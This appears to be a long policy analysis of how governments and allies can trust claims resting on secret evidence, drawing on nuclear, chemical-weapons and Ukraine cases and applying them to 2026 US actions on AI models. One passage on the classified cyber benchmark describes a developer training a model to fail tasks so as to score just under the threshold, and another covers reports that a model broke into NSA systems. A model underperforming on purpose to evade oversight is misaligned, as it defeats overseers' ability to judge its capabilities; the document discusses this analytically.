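In 2005 the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learned of documents, supplied by one member state, that seemed to show Iranian work on a nuclear weapon. The collection ran to more than a thousand pages and included letters, videos and engineering drawings. IAEA (2011) describes how the agency checked it. Staff questioned the state about its sources and its forensic tests on the documents. More than ten other states supplied material such as financial and travel records, and the agency added its own satellite images, inspections and interviews. It judged the information "overall, credible" because the people, dates and technical content were consistent.

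In early 2008 the agency also showed Iran some of the documents and let it respond. In a 117-page assessment, Iran confirmed some of the names, places and organisations but called the documents forgeries. A skilled forger would use real names, so the details Iran confirmed were weaker evidence of authenticity than they might seem. Outsiders also could not check whether the ten other states had got their information from the same source.

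Iran later cooperated more, and the IAEA's *Final Assessment on Past and Present Outstanding Issues regarding Iran's Nuclear Programme* (2015) confirmed some of the earlier claims but not others. Iran confirmed much of what the agency had heard about its organisations, though it still denied having had a weapons programme. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort on work relevant to a nuclear explosive device before the end of 2003. Member states had also reported that the programme had kilograms of uranium metal, but the agency judged that any such quantity would have been too small to distinguish from measurement error. It also judged that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and the acquisition of some relevant technical skills.

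That may have been too lenient. In 2018 Israeli agents took an archive of nuclear documents from Tehran. FDD (2019), a think tank that campaigns for pressure on Iran, said the archive showed that Iran had designed a weapon by 2003 and planned to build five warheads. This evidence again came from a hostile state's intelligence service, so it did little to settle the argument about whose claims the agency was trusting.

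Russian diplomats had been making that complaint for years. *Intel Inside* (Hibbs, 2012) reports that they called the agency's methods "intelligence-driven" and feared that bad information could serve as a pretext for Western interference. Iran's ambassador said much the same. Hibbs also notes that states may degrade a photograph before handing it over to hide the camera's capabilities, which makes the picture harder to authenticate.

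A body that can't collect most of its own evidence is also vulnerable to states sharing intelligence selectively. The United States gives the International Atomic Energy Agency more intelligence than any other state does, and critics point out that the agency has examined Iran much more closely than Pakistan, an American partner. The comparison is a little unfair, because Pakistan never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the agency has far fewer rights there. But the agency can hardly follow up leads that nobody gives it. Acton (2014), in *International Verification and Intelligence*, accepts that intelligence sharing is controversial and risky but considers it critical to effective verification.

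The best evidence of the International Atomic Energy Agency's independence is that it has rejected American claims. In March 2003, days before the invasion of Iraq, its director general, Mohamed ElBaradei, told the Security Council that documents purporting to show Iraqi uranium purchases from Niger were fake. An ally deciding whether to trust a similar body on AI should check whether that body has likewise contradicted the government that supplies most of its intelligence.

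The country under inspection also has to trust the inspecting body with its secrets. In November 2026, the head of Iran's atomic organisation accused Rafael Grossi, the IAEA's current director general, of passing information to Iran's enemies, Anadolu Agency's *İran* reported. The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA's Grossi* reported that by September the IAEA had been unable to verify Iran's nuclear programme for more than a year.

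### The Ukraine warnings

In October 2021, American intelligence agencies warned President Biden that Russia was preparing a large invasion of Ukraine. At the end of the month, Biden shared the warning with the leaders of Britain, France and Germany at a summit in Rome. In November, CIA director William Burns flew to Moscow to warn the Kremlin, and Avril Haines, the director of national intelligence, briefed NATO allies in Brussels. Britain reached the same conclusion as the United States.

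Both governments then published an unusual amount of what they knew:

- On December 3, the *Washington Post* reported on an unclassified American document with satellite photographs, and on an official's estimate that Russia might use up to 175,000 troops.
- On January 14, American officials said Russia had sent operatives to stage an attack that it could blame on Ukraine.
- On January 22, Britain said Moscow was considering a former Ukrainian MP, Yevhen Murayev, as the head of a puppet government.
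- On February 3, American officials said Russia planned to film a fake atrocity as a pretext for war.
- On February 17, Britain's defence ministry published a map of possible invasion routes.

Most of these releases contained conclusions but little evidence. When a reporter asked to see the declassified information about the fake film, the State Department's spokesman replied that he had just delivered it.

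The French and German governments could see the Russian troops near Ukraine, as could anyone with commercial satellite images, but they doubted that Vladimir Putin would order an invasion. General Thierry Burkhard, the head of France's armed forces, told *Le Monde* in March 2022 that French intelligence had thought conquering Ukraine would have a "monstrous" cost and that Russia had other options. Bruno Kahl, the head of Germany's foreign intelligence service, said in late January 2022 that he believed Russia had not yet decided to attack. He was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had to leave by road.

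French analysts correctly judged how badly an invasion would hurt Russia, but wrongly assumed that Putin saw it too. The troop build-up couldn't settle whether he would invade, because it fit a bluff about as well. Evidence of Putin's plans could settle it, but Washington and London needed to protect that evidence most. Allies would face a similar problem with AI research, since they might see a company's computing power grow without being able to tell whether AI had caused its faster progress.

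France and Germany had opposed the invasion of Iraq in 2003, and the failure of the American case for it gave them a reason to doubt the warning about Ukraine. Antony Blinken, the secretary of state, acknowledged the problem at the Security Council on February 17, 2022, and said he had come to prevent a war, not to start one. But Iraq can't fully explain their doubt, because Britain had made the same mistake in 2002 and still believed the warning in 2021. British analysts had worked closely with American ones for decades and probably saw more of the material. France and Germany were also still negotiating. Emmanuel Macron went to Moscow on February 7 and Olaf Scholz on February 15, and accepting the forecast would have meant admitting that their talks were probably futile. Even Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, complained in January that the warnings were causing panic and hurting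 the economy.

Russia invaded on February 24. France replaced the head of its military intelligence within weeks, and European governments gave later American warnings more weight. But many American officials had wrongly expected Kyiv to fall within days. They had good sources on Putin's plans but misjudged the Ukrainian army. An agency that correctly reports a laboratory's plan to automate its research could likewise misjudge whether the plan will work.

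The warnings also restored trust because everyone could see within four months that they were right. A finding about AI research may never be publicly confirmed in this way.

### When the evidence belongs to a foreign company

An ally without a leading AI company can't easily replicate a finding about another country's company. It would need a comparable model, a great deal of computing power and the records showing which work was done by AI and which by people. Even Britain, where Google DeepMind has its headquarters, would have to ask the company's American owner for those records.

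If the finding concerns an American company, the American government may hold the company's records in confidence. An ally might then need permission from both the government and the company to see them. The company has a reason to refuse, because AI companies in the allied country may want to read the same records. Carnegie and Carson apply their dilemma to company information as well as intelligence. For example, in a trade dispute that began in the 1990s, Canada withheld company information that could have helped it answer Brazil's complaint about aircraft subsidies.

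An international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could in principle examine company logs and national intelligence together, then publish a conclusion. It would need enough AI specialists to challenge the companies, and better security than most of them have, because a single theft could expose several companies' secrets. Companies and states would still choose what to show it. Their participation would be voluntary at first, unlike Iran's obligations to the IAEA, so a company could leave to avoid difficult questions.

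More modestly, the ally could send its own experts to the company. They could draw a random sample of work records, question the staff who did the work and take home only their notes. The company would disclose little, and the ally would have a judgement from people it employs.

### The Five Eyes statement

The United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, known as the Five Eyes, share intelligence more freely than almost any other countries. On June 22, 2026, the heads of their cybersecurity agencies issued a joint warning, NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026). They thought frontier AI models would exceed the industry's expectations and transform both attack and defence in cyberspace, and wrote that "the timeline is not years, it is months."

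They published no evidence for this. They named no model, described no tests or sources, and gave no likelihood or confidence level. It is also unclear what they expected to happen within months. CyberScoop's *Intel agencies* took them to mean that models with advanced hacking abilities would become publicly available, while Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* took them to mean that the threat could change sharply.

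Six officials, two of them American, signed the warning, but readers can't tell whether any of the five countries had checked the claim separately. Canada's two reports, discussed earlier, show how much separate checking matters. The warning had some outside support, because many independent experts had been saying similar things for a year.

The agencies arguably didn't need to prove much, because most of their advice would be worth following even if the forecast were wrong. They told organisations to install security updates faster, replace obsolete systems and rehearse for breaches, and admitted that none of this was new. A government that wanted its allies to give up billions in trade would need to show them much more evidence.

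### What allied institutes can check

Ten days before the statement, the United States ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its strongest models, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The company complied by shutting the models off for all customers. TechSpot's *Anthropic Mythos AI reportedly cracked NSA classified systems* reported that this locked Britain's AI Security Institute out of systems it was evaluating. The first partial release, on June 26, went only to selected American organisations (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*). So when Britain's cybersecurity chief signed the joint warning, his government's main testers could not examine some of the most relevant models.

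The institute is the best-known of the allied government bodies that test AI. It has relied on voluntary agreements with companies, some of which have let it test models before release. In late 2024, for example, it and its American counterpart jointly tested a Claude model and OpenAI's o1. The institute also writes its own tests, so its results don't depend entirely on a company's measurements.

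Other allied institutes have generally had less access. Singapore's took part in Google DeepMind's double-blind trial in August 2026, but the trial used a small model that was already available to the public. When the British, American and Singaporean institutes ran their first joint testing exercise in 2024, they used Meta's Llama 3.1, which anyone could download. The European Union has a firmer legal position because its AI Act lets the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models on the EU market and demand access to them, including source code. That power may not cover a model that a company uses only for its own research.

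A foreign institute can therefore test a released model much as any customer can. To test an unreleased one, it generally needs the company's consent and, as the June order showed, may also need the US government's. With both, it could give the model research tasks that the company had never seen and measure how well it did. These tests would independently check what the model can do, but not how much of the company's research it does. To check that, the institute would need work records, computing budgets and interviews, which is closer to the access that Anthropic gives METR.

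Repeated testing would help even without those records. An institute that had given every new model the same secret research tasks for two years could check a declared jump in automation against its own scores. A lockout like the one in June would leave a gap in those scores, possibly at the point where the jump happened.

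## How earlier declarations on secret evidence fared

The closest parallel to a declaration about AI research is probably President Truman's announcement in September 1949 that an atomic explosion had occurred in the Soviet Union. Truman was also announcing a new level of capability, and the public could not see the evidence.

### The Soviet test of 1949

On September 3, 1949, an American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska picked up radioactive dust on a paper filter. The dust set off the 112th alert of a secret Air Force detection system. Natural events such as earthquakes had caused the previous 111, according to Burr's (2009) collection of declassified records. The first reading barely met the criteria for an alert, but a second filter from the same plane gave a substantially higher one, and within four days a laboratory had found the products of nuclear fission.

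A reactor accident could also have released the fission products. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, scientists told the difference by comparing hundreds of samples from across the northern hemisphere. The samples matched in composition and age over such a wide area that they must have come from one large reaction. A bomb creates its fission products in an instant, whereas a reactor builds them up over weeks or months, so matching ages point to a bomb.

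William Webster, who handled atomic energy for the defense secretary, expected some people to doubt the result anyway. It depended on expert interpretation of indirect evidence, and it meant that the Soviet Union had succeeded sooner than most experts had predicted. He suggested that a few eminent scientists check it. The panel's chairman was Vannevar Bush, who had directed American military research during the war. He was by then a private citizen, and both the military and the Commission were likely to accept him. The other members included Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. On September 19 the panel questioned the scientists who had collected and analysed the samples, and agreed unanimously that the evidence was "consistent with the view" that an atomic bomb had exploded on August 29.

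The panel was only one of several checks on the finding. Britain sent up its own planes when the radioactive air passed north of Scotland. US Navy scientists found debris in rainwater from Alaska and Washington, and Los Alamos analysed a sample separately from the Air Force's contractor. The finding therefore had much better support than a company's claim would have if several reviewers all relied on the company's own logs.

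Officials then argued about whether to tell the public. Britain had just devalued the pound, and Truman thought two shocks at once would be too much. Savage (1949), a State Department official who helped prepare answers to likely questions, wrote that Truman's press secretary felt Americans had had about all the bad news they could stand. But Robert Bacher, a physicist on the panel, warned that about 300 people already knew and that somebody would leak the news.

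The wording became firmer by the time of the public announcement. Burr writes that on September 9 the CIA's director told Truman about abnormal radioactivity over the North Pacific and offered an atomic explosion in Asia as only the first of his hypotheses. Ten days later, the panel used the phrase "consistent with". On September 23, Truman said in a public statement that the government had evidence of a recent atomic explosion in the Soviet Union (Truman Library, 1949). New samples justified much of the change, but the statement gave no date, place or method and didn't mention the panel.

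Truman had also written "explosion" where he could have written "bomb". According to the Greymouth Evening Star's *American Policy* (1949), Secretary of State Dean Acheson told reporters he was assuming it was a weapon, but he wouldn't say exactly where it had gone off. Members of the congressional committee on atomic energy learned little more at a private briefing, where Webster politely deflected their questions about the detection system.

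Most people believed the announcement. Britain and Canada made their own announcements on the same day, according to Papers Past's *Russians Have Bomb*, and most American newspapers reported the news calmly. The Soviet news agency Tass didn't deny an explosion, but suggested that foreigners might have noticed blasting for canals and mines. It also said the Soviet Union had possessed the secret of the bomb since 1947. American officials doubted that date because their instruments would almost certainly have detected an earlier test (Papers Past's *Grave Doubts Held*).

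The announcement of the Soviet test was easier to believe because it embarrassed the American government. Three days earlier, CIA analysts had repeated that mid-1953 was the most probable date for a Soviet bomb. But the finding also partly served the government's interests. A plan to make more nuclear weapons was already in draft, and Hewlett and Duncan call the Soviet test an impressive new argument for it.

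Some of the main doubters were inside the government. Louis Johnson, the defense secretary, at first sided with the 5% of experts who disputed the evidence. Truman also delayed because he wanted to be sure, according to an aide's notes in the National Security Archive's *Statement by the President* (1949). Soon after he left office in 1953, he told a reporter, "I am not convinced they have the bomb." Time's *Of A-Bombs & Squirrel Heads* pointed out that this reversed a series of announcements he had been responsible for. The 1949 statement gave neither a likelihood nor a level of confidence, so its readers couldn't tell that the president had doubts.

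The finding was correct. The Soviet Union had tested a plutonium bomb in Kazakhstan on August 29. The Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note* records that when the White House announced another Soviet test in October 1951, it again refused, on security grounds, to give details. The secrecy kept more from Americans than from the Soviet government, which learned from spies at the British Embassy how the United States had detected the first test. The public had no authoritative account until 1995, when two anthropologists pieced one together from declassified records.

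### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Alexander Haig, Ronald Reagan's secretary of state, accused the Soviet Union of supplying poisons made by fungi to its allies in Southeast Asia, and told an audience in Berlin that the United States had found "physical evidence". This included leaves and stems from Cambodia in which a University of Minnesota laboratory had found three toxins called trichothecenes. Most of the accusations had come from Hmong refugees, whom the CIA had once recruited to fight communists in Laos. They described aircraft releasing a yellow liquid that fell like rain and made people vomit blood. *The "Yellow Rain" Controversy* (Tucker, 2001) gives the case for both sides.

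Haig had no equivalent of the Bush panel. A classified intelligence estimate in February 1982 said the evidence of the Soviet role was not "proof in the scientific sense", but called the case "thoroughly convincing". The State Department published a 32-page version the next month. Britain, France and Canada publicly supported the charge, while Australia was openly sceptical. Laos and Vietnam had refused to let in United Nations investigators, who could neither confirm nor dismiss the allegations.

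Unlike the dust in 1949, some of the samples reached scientists outside the government. A British defence scientist had already examined some under a microscope in January 1982 and found they were mostly pollen. American officials made this public in November. They said the pollen helped keep the poison in victims' lungs, and one of them called the combination "a very clever, clever mixture".

Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biochemist, doubted this and had a pollen specialist examine samples from several sources. The pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and its composition differed even between spots on the same leaf, which would be odd for a factory-made weapon. The grains were also hollow, as if something had digested them. A bee expert thought the description of the spots fit bee droppings. In March 1984 he, Meselson and a Thai colleague watched wild honeybees in Thailand cover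 an acre or more with yellow spots while flying almost too high to see. Villagers in China had mistaken a similar shower for poison in 1976.

Bees could explain the spots but not the toxins. Meselson and Robinson (2008), in *The Yellow Rain Affair*, set out how other laboratories failed to find any:

| Laboratory | Samples from alleged attacks | Samples with toxins |
|---|---|---|
| University of Minnesota | About 80 of blood and urine | Nearly 40% |
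| US Army, Maryland | 251 from the environment | None |
| Porton Down, Britain | About 50 from the environment and 20 from people | None |
| Swedish defence research institute | About 50 | None |

Even more damaging, a 1987 report from the American military's medical intelligence centre found that the Minnesota laboratory had reported toxins in 24 of 146 people (16%) tested only for comparison. Positive results were a little over twice as common among the alleged victims. By Bayes' theorem, a positive result should have shifted belief only modestly, even leaving aside whether the laboratory had contaminated its samples.

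The government also had unpublished evidence against its case. A joint team from the State and Defense Departments worked in Thailand from 1983 to 1986 and re-interviewed some of the earlier witnesses. One man who had claimed to see attacks "with his own eyes" now said that he had only heard about them. A resistance leader had lived for eight years in the area where most attacks in Laos had supposedly happened, but he had never experienced one. In November 1985 the team told Washington that the information from Laos was too incomplete or implausible to support conclusions. Meselson and Robinson learned of this only from declassified telegrams.

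Haig's published report also relied on a Lao pilot who said he had fired rockets containing what he guessed was poison. More than a year before the report, an American Air Force pilot had questioned the Lao pilot again and concluded that the rockets were very unlikely to have held toxic agents. The report omitted that conclusion, much as the Iraq white paper later omitted dissents.

Defenders of the charge had some good arguments. Toxins on leaves can break down within a week, so laboratories that tested old samples might have missed them. But the Minnesota laboratory reported its highest level in a sample it received seven months after the alleged attack, which doesn't fit this explanation well. Defenders also asked why bees that had always lived in the region should cause alarm only where communist armies were fighting rebels. Meselson's group replied that people under attack might easily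 link yellow showers with illness, and that reports would naturally come from places where American officials were asking for them.

The officials said they also had compelling secret intelligence. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's yearbook responded in 1986 that it would be wrong to pay attention to such statements. That goes too far if it means that secret evidence can never count, but by then outsiders had examined the public evidence and found it poor. They had little reason to think the secret evidence was better.

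Declassification didn't settle the argument. The Federation of American Scientists' *Yellow Rain Revisited* (2002) expected newly released intelligence to revive the debate, and it did. Katz and Singer (2007), in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, reviewed a large body of declassified evidence and concluded that it strongly, but not definitively, indicated that chemical or biological weapons had been used. Meselson and Robinson, also using declassified records, concluded that nobody had used anything beyond riot-control agents. Haig's claim about fungal toxins now looks wrong, but ruling out every other chemical is harder. Tucker mentions reports that North Vietnamese forces had used an unidentified incapacitating agent in 1968 and 1969.

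*Yellow Rain* (Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson, 1987) reports that the US government was still repeating the charge in 1987. The government had not withdrawn it when Tucker wrote in 2001. Three scientists at the US Army's own chemical research centre called the investigation a prime example of how not to do one.

### The flash of September 1979

A nuclear explosion in the atmosphere produces a distinctive double flash, because its shock wave briefly hides the fireball. On September 22, 1979, one of the American Vela satellites, which were built to watch for secret nuclear tests, recorded such a flash from somewhere over the South Atlantic or the southern Indian Ocean. Earlier flashes like it had come from nuclear explosions. But this satellite was ten years old and past its design life, no other satellite saw the flash, and American planes found no debris.

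The government kept the matter secret until ABC News reported it on October 25. The State Department then confirmed that there was an indication of a possible nuclear explosion, and stressed that nothing had corroborated it. But a paper for the National Security Council that same week reported that the intelligence agencies had high confidence that a low-yield nuclear explosion had occurred.

President Carter's science adviser asked a panel of outside scientists to look at the data. Jack Ruina, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, chaired the panel, and its members included the physicists Luis Alvarez and Richard Garwin. The public version of their report, released in the summer of 1980, concluded that the signal was probably not from a nuclear explosion. The satellite's two light sensors gave readings of the second flash that differed more than they should have if the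 light had come from far away on Earth. The panel thought a tiny meteoroid might have hit the satellite and thrown off particles that reflected sunlight into the sensors.

The Defense Intelligence Agency and many scientists at the American weapons laboratories still thought it was a nuclear test. The Naval Research Laboratory linked underwater sounds to an explosion near the Prince Edward Islands, south-east of Africa, but the government has never released the laboratory's full report. So two groups with clearances studied much of the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions, and outsiders could not see enough of it to judge which group was right.

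The panel's conclusion suited the White House, because American law could have required sanctions against either of the main suspects, Israel and South Africa. Confirming an Israeli test would also have complicated the peace treaty that Carter had just helped negotiate between Israel and Egypt. This gave people who disagreed with the panel an easy explanation for its conclusion, but it doesn't show that the panel was biased, since several members had strong reputations for independence.

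Carter's diary, published in 2010, made the panel's conclusion look weaker. In February 1980 he wrote that his scientists increasingly believed Israel had tested a bomb near southern Africa. His administration publicly discounted that possibility, though he had some reason to believe it. Truman, by contrast, had announced a test that he privately doubted.

Israel has never acknowledged a test. In 1993 South Africa revealed that it had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them, but said it had never tested one. In 2018 Lars-Erik De Geer and Christopher Wright argued that radioactive iodine in the thyroids of Australian sheep, together with the underwater sounds, pointed to a nuclear explosion. Many specialists now agree with them, although the classified records that might settle the question are still incomplete.

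### Syria in 2013

On August 21, 2013, rockets carrying the nerve agent sarin struck rebel-held suburbs of Damascus. Within days the American and British governments blamed the Syrian government and prepared for air strikes.

Britain published a letter to the prime minister, David Cameron, from Jon Day, the chairman of the Joint Intelligence Committee. The committee judged it "highly likely" that the Syrian government was responsible for the attack, and had high confidence in everything except why the government would mount such a large attack at that time. Day wrote that Cameron had seen all the intelligence, some of it highly sensitive. The public argument relied mostly on elimination. The committee believed that the Syrian government had used chemical weapons before and that the opposition could not have mounted an attack on this scale. Readers had to trust that the committee had not overlooked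 another explanation.

This was one of the better declarations by the standards of the earlier section on likelihood and confidence. The committee stated both and admitted what it didn't understand. It still failed to persuade the House of Commons, which rejected the government's motion on August 29 by 285 votes to 272, even though the motion promised a second vote before any British strike. Cameron told MPs that nobody could be completely certain who was responsible and that the Iraq war had poisoned public opinion. Labour, the main opposition party, wanted to wait for United Nations inspectors and for compelling evidence.

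The vote reflected more than MPs' views of the intelligence. Some opponents thought the Syrian government was probably guilty but doubted that missiles would help or that Britain could stay out of the wider war. The Commons also rejected Labour's amendment, which would have allowed force under stricter conditions.

The White House published its own assessment the next day. It stated "high confidence" that the Syrian government had carried out the attack, and described satellite detections of rocket launches and intercepted communications without releasing them. It put the death toll at 1,429, compared with at least 350 in the British letter. The assessment didn't explain how anyone had reached such an exact figure, which made it easier for sceptics to challenge. President Obama asked Congress to authorise strikes, but Russia proposed that Syria give up its chemical weapons, so neither chamber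 held a final vote.

United Nations inspectors had reached Damascus before the attack to investigate earlier allegations. *Assessing Readiness of International Investigations into Alleged Biological Weapons Use* describes the system they worked under, which the UN General Assembly set up in 1987 to investigate reports of chemical and biological weapons. On September 16 the inspectors reported clear and convincing evidence that rockets had delivered sarin. Their mandate did not let them say who had fired the rockets. In 2014 a separate UN commission concluded that the attackers probably had access to the Syrian military's stockpile.

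The inspectors' measurements also let outsiders test the American account. Two weapons specialists, Richard Lloyd and Theodore Postol, calculated that one type of rocket could fly only about two kilometres, too short a range for some of the launch areas that an official American map implied. Other investigators found that Syrian government forces had held positions within that range. The main finding therefore still held, although the map had probably been wrong about some of the launch areas.

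### What the cases have in common

| | Soviet test, 1949 | Yellow rain, 1981 | Flash, 1979 | Syria, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Could outsiders test it later? | Yes, though the details took decades | Yes, and the samples undermined it | Only in part | Yes for sarin; less directly for responsibility |
| Declarant's visible motive | Mixed | To put pressure on Moscow | To avoid finding a test | To justify air strikes |
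| Action demanded | Almost none | Condemnation and an end to the attacks | None | Military force |
| Recent failure | None as prominent as Iraq | None as prominent as Iraq | None as prominent as Iraq | Iraq |
| Conduct of the accused | Claimed to have the bomb | Denied the charge; Laos and Vietnam kept investigators out | Israel admitted nothing; South Africa denied a test | Denied the attack but gave up declared weapons |
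| Reception | Widely believed | Allies divided, many scientists sceptical | Specialists divided | Many believed it; the Commons refused force |

These four cases can suggest which factors matter, but they cannot prove it. There are more factors than cases, and in 1949 nearly all the factors favoured belief, so nobody can tell which ones persuaded people. The cases were also chosen partly because they are famous, which makes them less likely to include declarations that everyone quietly accepted.

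These cases tentatively suggest that being able to test a claim affects how an argument ends more than how it begins. Newspapers believed Truman at once, although they had no fallout to examine, and the discovery of pollen in the yellow rain took more than a year to become public. The automation of AI research would leave no evidence as distinctive as fallout, because extra computing power could also explain faster progress, much as a meteoroid might explain the double flash.

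How people respond to a declaration probably depends heavily on what it asks them to do. Truman asked only for support for international control of atomic energy, which his government already favoured, and people could accept his claim without giving anything up. Cameron had better wording and a published intelligence judgement, but he wanted MPs to move towards war ten years after the Commons had approved the invasion of Iraq. We can't tell from his defeat how much of the opposition was due to Iraq and how much to the proposal itself.

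These cases show less clearly how motive affects accuracy, because every declarant had a motive. Truman's finding was true, though it helped those who wanted more nuclear weapons. Carter's White House had reasons to prefer the meteoroid explanation, and may still have been right. But in the yellow rain case, the motive seems to have affected the investigation as well as the audience. Officials asked refugees leading questions, treated a hypothesis as a conclusion and kept contrary findings secret.

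The accused party's response is useful evidence only if it would have been different had the charge been false. Laos and Vietnam might have refused to admit investigators whether or not they were using poison. Syria's surrender of weapons showed that it had a chemical arsenal, but not that it had fired those rockets. Even the Soviet reply in 1949 was ambiguous, because a government without a bomb might also have wanted its rivals to think it had one. If Washington declared that a Chinese laboratory had automated its research and the laboratory agreed, its agreement would be ambiguous for the same reason.

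## US government claims about AI models on classified evidence

In June 2026, the US government created a permanent procedure for reaching secret findings about AI models. In the following six months, it twice imposed or called for measures based on evidence about AI that the public couldn't see. Neither case concerned the automation of AI research, but many of the same officials would probably handle a declaration about it.

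### The order of June 2

On June 2, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which the White House published as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order gave several agencies 60 days to produce a classified benchmark for the "advanced cyber capabilities" of AI models and a voluntary framework through which developers could show the government their models.

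A model that crosses the benchmark's threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps protect American ones, decides which models have crossed it. The director has to consult other officials, including the national cyber director and the president's science adviser, but doesn't need their agreement.

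Under the framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", and help choose those partners. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* says the 30 days end at the public release, but under the order they end at the release to partners, which may come well before that.

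An earlier draft gave the government's testers 90 days, three times as long. Trump rejected that draft hours before he was due to sign it, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China. David Sacks, the White House AI adviser, called the shorter period a game changer because companies could comply without delaying their products.

Companies can't refuse the label, although they can refuse to hand over their models. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, complained that developers can neither see nor contest the benchmark the NSA uses to apply the label. The agencies share their assessments with developers only "as appropriate". The criterion, evidence and finding can therefore all be secret, and the developer may know little more than the public. The order doesn't require the NSA to state its confidence, record dissents or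 let an outsider check its work.

The order expressly creates no power to license models or block their release, so a mistaken label would do little legal harm. A label can still matter, because some companies, such as those that want government contracts, may not feel free to ignore it.

The benchmark measures hacking ability, so it wouldn't detect a model that was mediocre at attacking networks but excellent at designing machine learning experiments. The framework's timing is also wrong for research automation, because the 30 days are counted back from a release and a company may never release the model that does its research. Anthropic had no plans to release Model 2, so the 30-day period for that model might never have begun. A developer could still ask the government about such a model but wouldn't have to.

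### The argument over secrecy

The order gives no reason for classifying the benchmark, but there are good ones. A realistic hacking test may contain security flaws that nobody has fixed, and publishing it would help attackers. The choice of tasks could also reveal the NSA's own hacking abilities. And developers could cheat if they knew the details. If the test had 100 tasks and the threshold were 60, for example, a company that knew the tasks and the threshold could train its model to fail enough tasks to score 59.

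The same secrecy would let the NSA raise the threshold to 70 just before a favoured company's model scored 65, and nobody outside would know. By contrast, when Anthropic rewrote its threshold for biological weapons, readers could compare the old wording with the new. The NSA could reduce suspicion of such changes without publishing any tasks, by reporting how many models it had tested and labelled and publishing a fingerprint of the threshold before each round of tests.

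Withholding the framework is harder to justify, since it sets out how companies hand over their models and needn't reveal how the NSA tests them. The White House announced on August 3 that the framework was final, but it hadn't released the document or said when companies would start using it, according to Wang's *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps* (2026). The framework isn't classified, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had reviewed a draft. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

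The government may have reasonable grounds for keeping parts of the document private, such as the security arrangements for storing a company's model, but it could redact those parts. Withholding the whole document looks more like convenience, or an effort to keep the terms negotiable.

Smaller developers have the clearest complaint. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reported that the plan would exempt some models that anyone can download. But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the White House largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A developer that can't read the exemption can't be sure it qualifies, while its largest competitors have had time to prepare. Stan also reports that a coalition of groups from the left and the right wanted the framework published.

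Protect Democracy, a nonprofit group that litigates over the use of executive power, has sued over the framework. Such suits usually rely on the Freedom of Information Act, which requires an agency to justify withholding a record under one of nine exemptions. The exemption for classified records wouldn't protect an unclassified framework, so the government would need another, such as the one for confidential business information or the one for internal deliberations. The act covers agencies such as the Treasury but not the president's closest advisers, so the outcome can depend on who holds the document. Even if Protect Democracy won completely, the public would learn only how companies submit their models, and the NSA's criterion would stay secret.

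### Mythos in June

On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, the government issued the directive that barred foreign nationals from two Anthropic models and led the company to shut them off for everyone. The order is very unlikely to have been the legal basis for the directive, because it disclaims any power to control releases.

The day before, Senator Mark Warner, the senior Democrat on the Senate intelligence committee, had commented on Anthropic's Mythos model and classified systems. News outlets soon ran headlines saying that Mythos had broken into the NSA's own systems. The Associated Press then reported an official correction.

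Such a headline could describe an authorized test or a real break-in. Agencies often pay people to attack their systems to find weaknesses, and a model that succeeded in such a test would have done what its users wanted. An unauthorized break-in by a model would be a security disaster. Outsiders had only a senator's remark and a correction, with no evidence to show which had happened. Like Senator Graham in 2002, Warner probably couldn't lawfully have produced any proof.

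The timing encouraged people to connect the remark with the directive, but a coincidence of one day is weak evidence. It helps to separate what was on the record from what people inferred:

| Status | What outsiders had |
|---|---|
| On the record | Foreign nationals had to lose access to two models on June 12, and the government lifted the controls on June 30 |
| Said by someone with access, then corrected | Warner's remark about classified systems |
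| Never explained | The evidence behind the directive, any connection with Warner's remark, and what had changed by June 30 |

Anthropic objected to the directive. The company knew its models better than anyone, but it was losing business and would probably have objected even if the danger was real. More than 100 security specialists signed a letter about the controls. They had less money at stake, and they could judge how losing the models affected network defenders. According to Breaking Defense, Anthropic had earlier given about 150 organisations and experts in cyber defence a preview of Mythos so that they could fix flaws before attackers found them. However, the signatories couldn't assess the government's reason for the directive without seeing the evidence.

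The end of the controls after 18 days was as hard to interpret as the beginning. Anthropic might have added safeguards that satisfied the government, officials might have decided that the evidence was weaker than they first thought, or they might have given in to pressure from companies and allies. Each explanation would justify a different level of trust in the next directive.

### The encryption warning

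The government's second claim, which reached far more people, concerned encryption, the mathematics that keeps messages and bank transactions private. Governments and companies have been moving to newer "post-quantum" encryption methods designed to resist attacks by quantum computers.

By late November 2026, rumours were circulating that AI was close to solving P versus NP, a 55-year-old question about whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Depending on the answer, much of modern encryption could be in doubt. The public then learned the following, a piece at a time:

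| Date | Source | What outsiders learned | What stayed secret |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 30 | Anthropic | Its models had found a theoretical attack on two post-quantum standards | Little; the company published the research |
| December 2 | The NSA | AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use | The companies and the algorithms |
| December 2 | The NSA and two other federal offices | There was no "immediate and widespread threat" | The reasons for this judgement |
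| December 2 | Eight technology companies | They supported a faster upgrade | The content of their briefings |
| December 5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | Each had found mathematical weaknesses in some existing encryption | Methods and exact discovery dates |
| December 6 | Axios | The government had asked companies to pause some of this work | Which companies complied |

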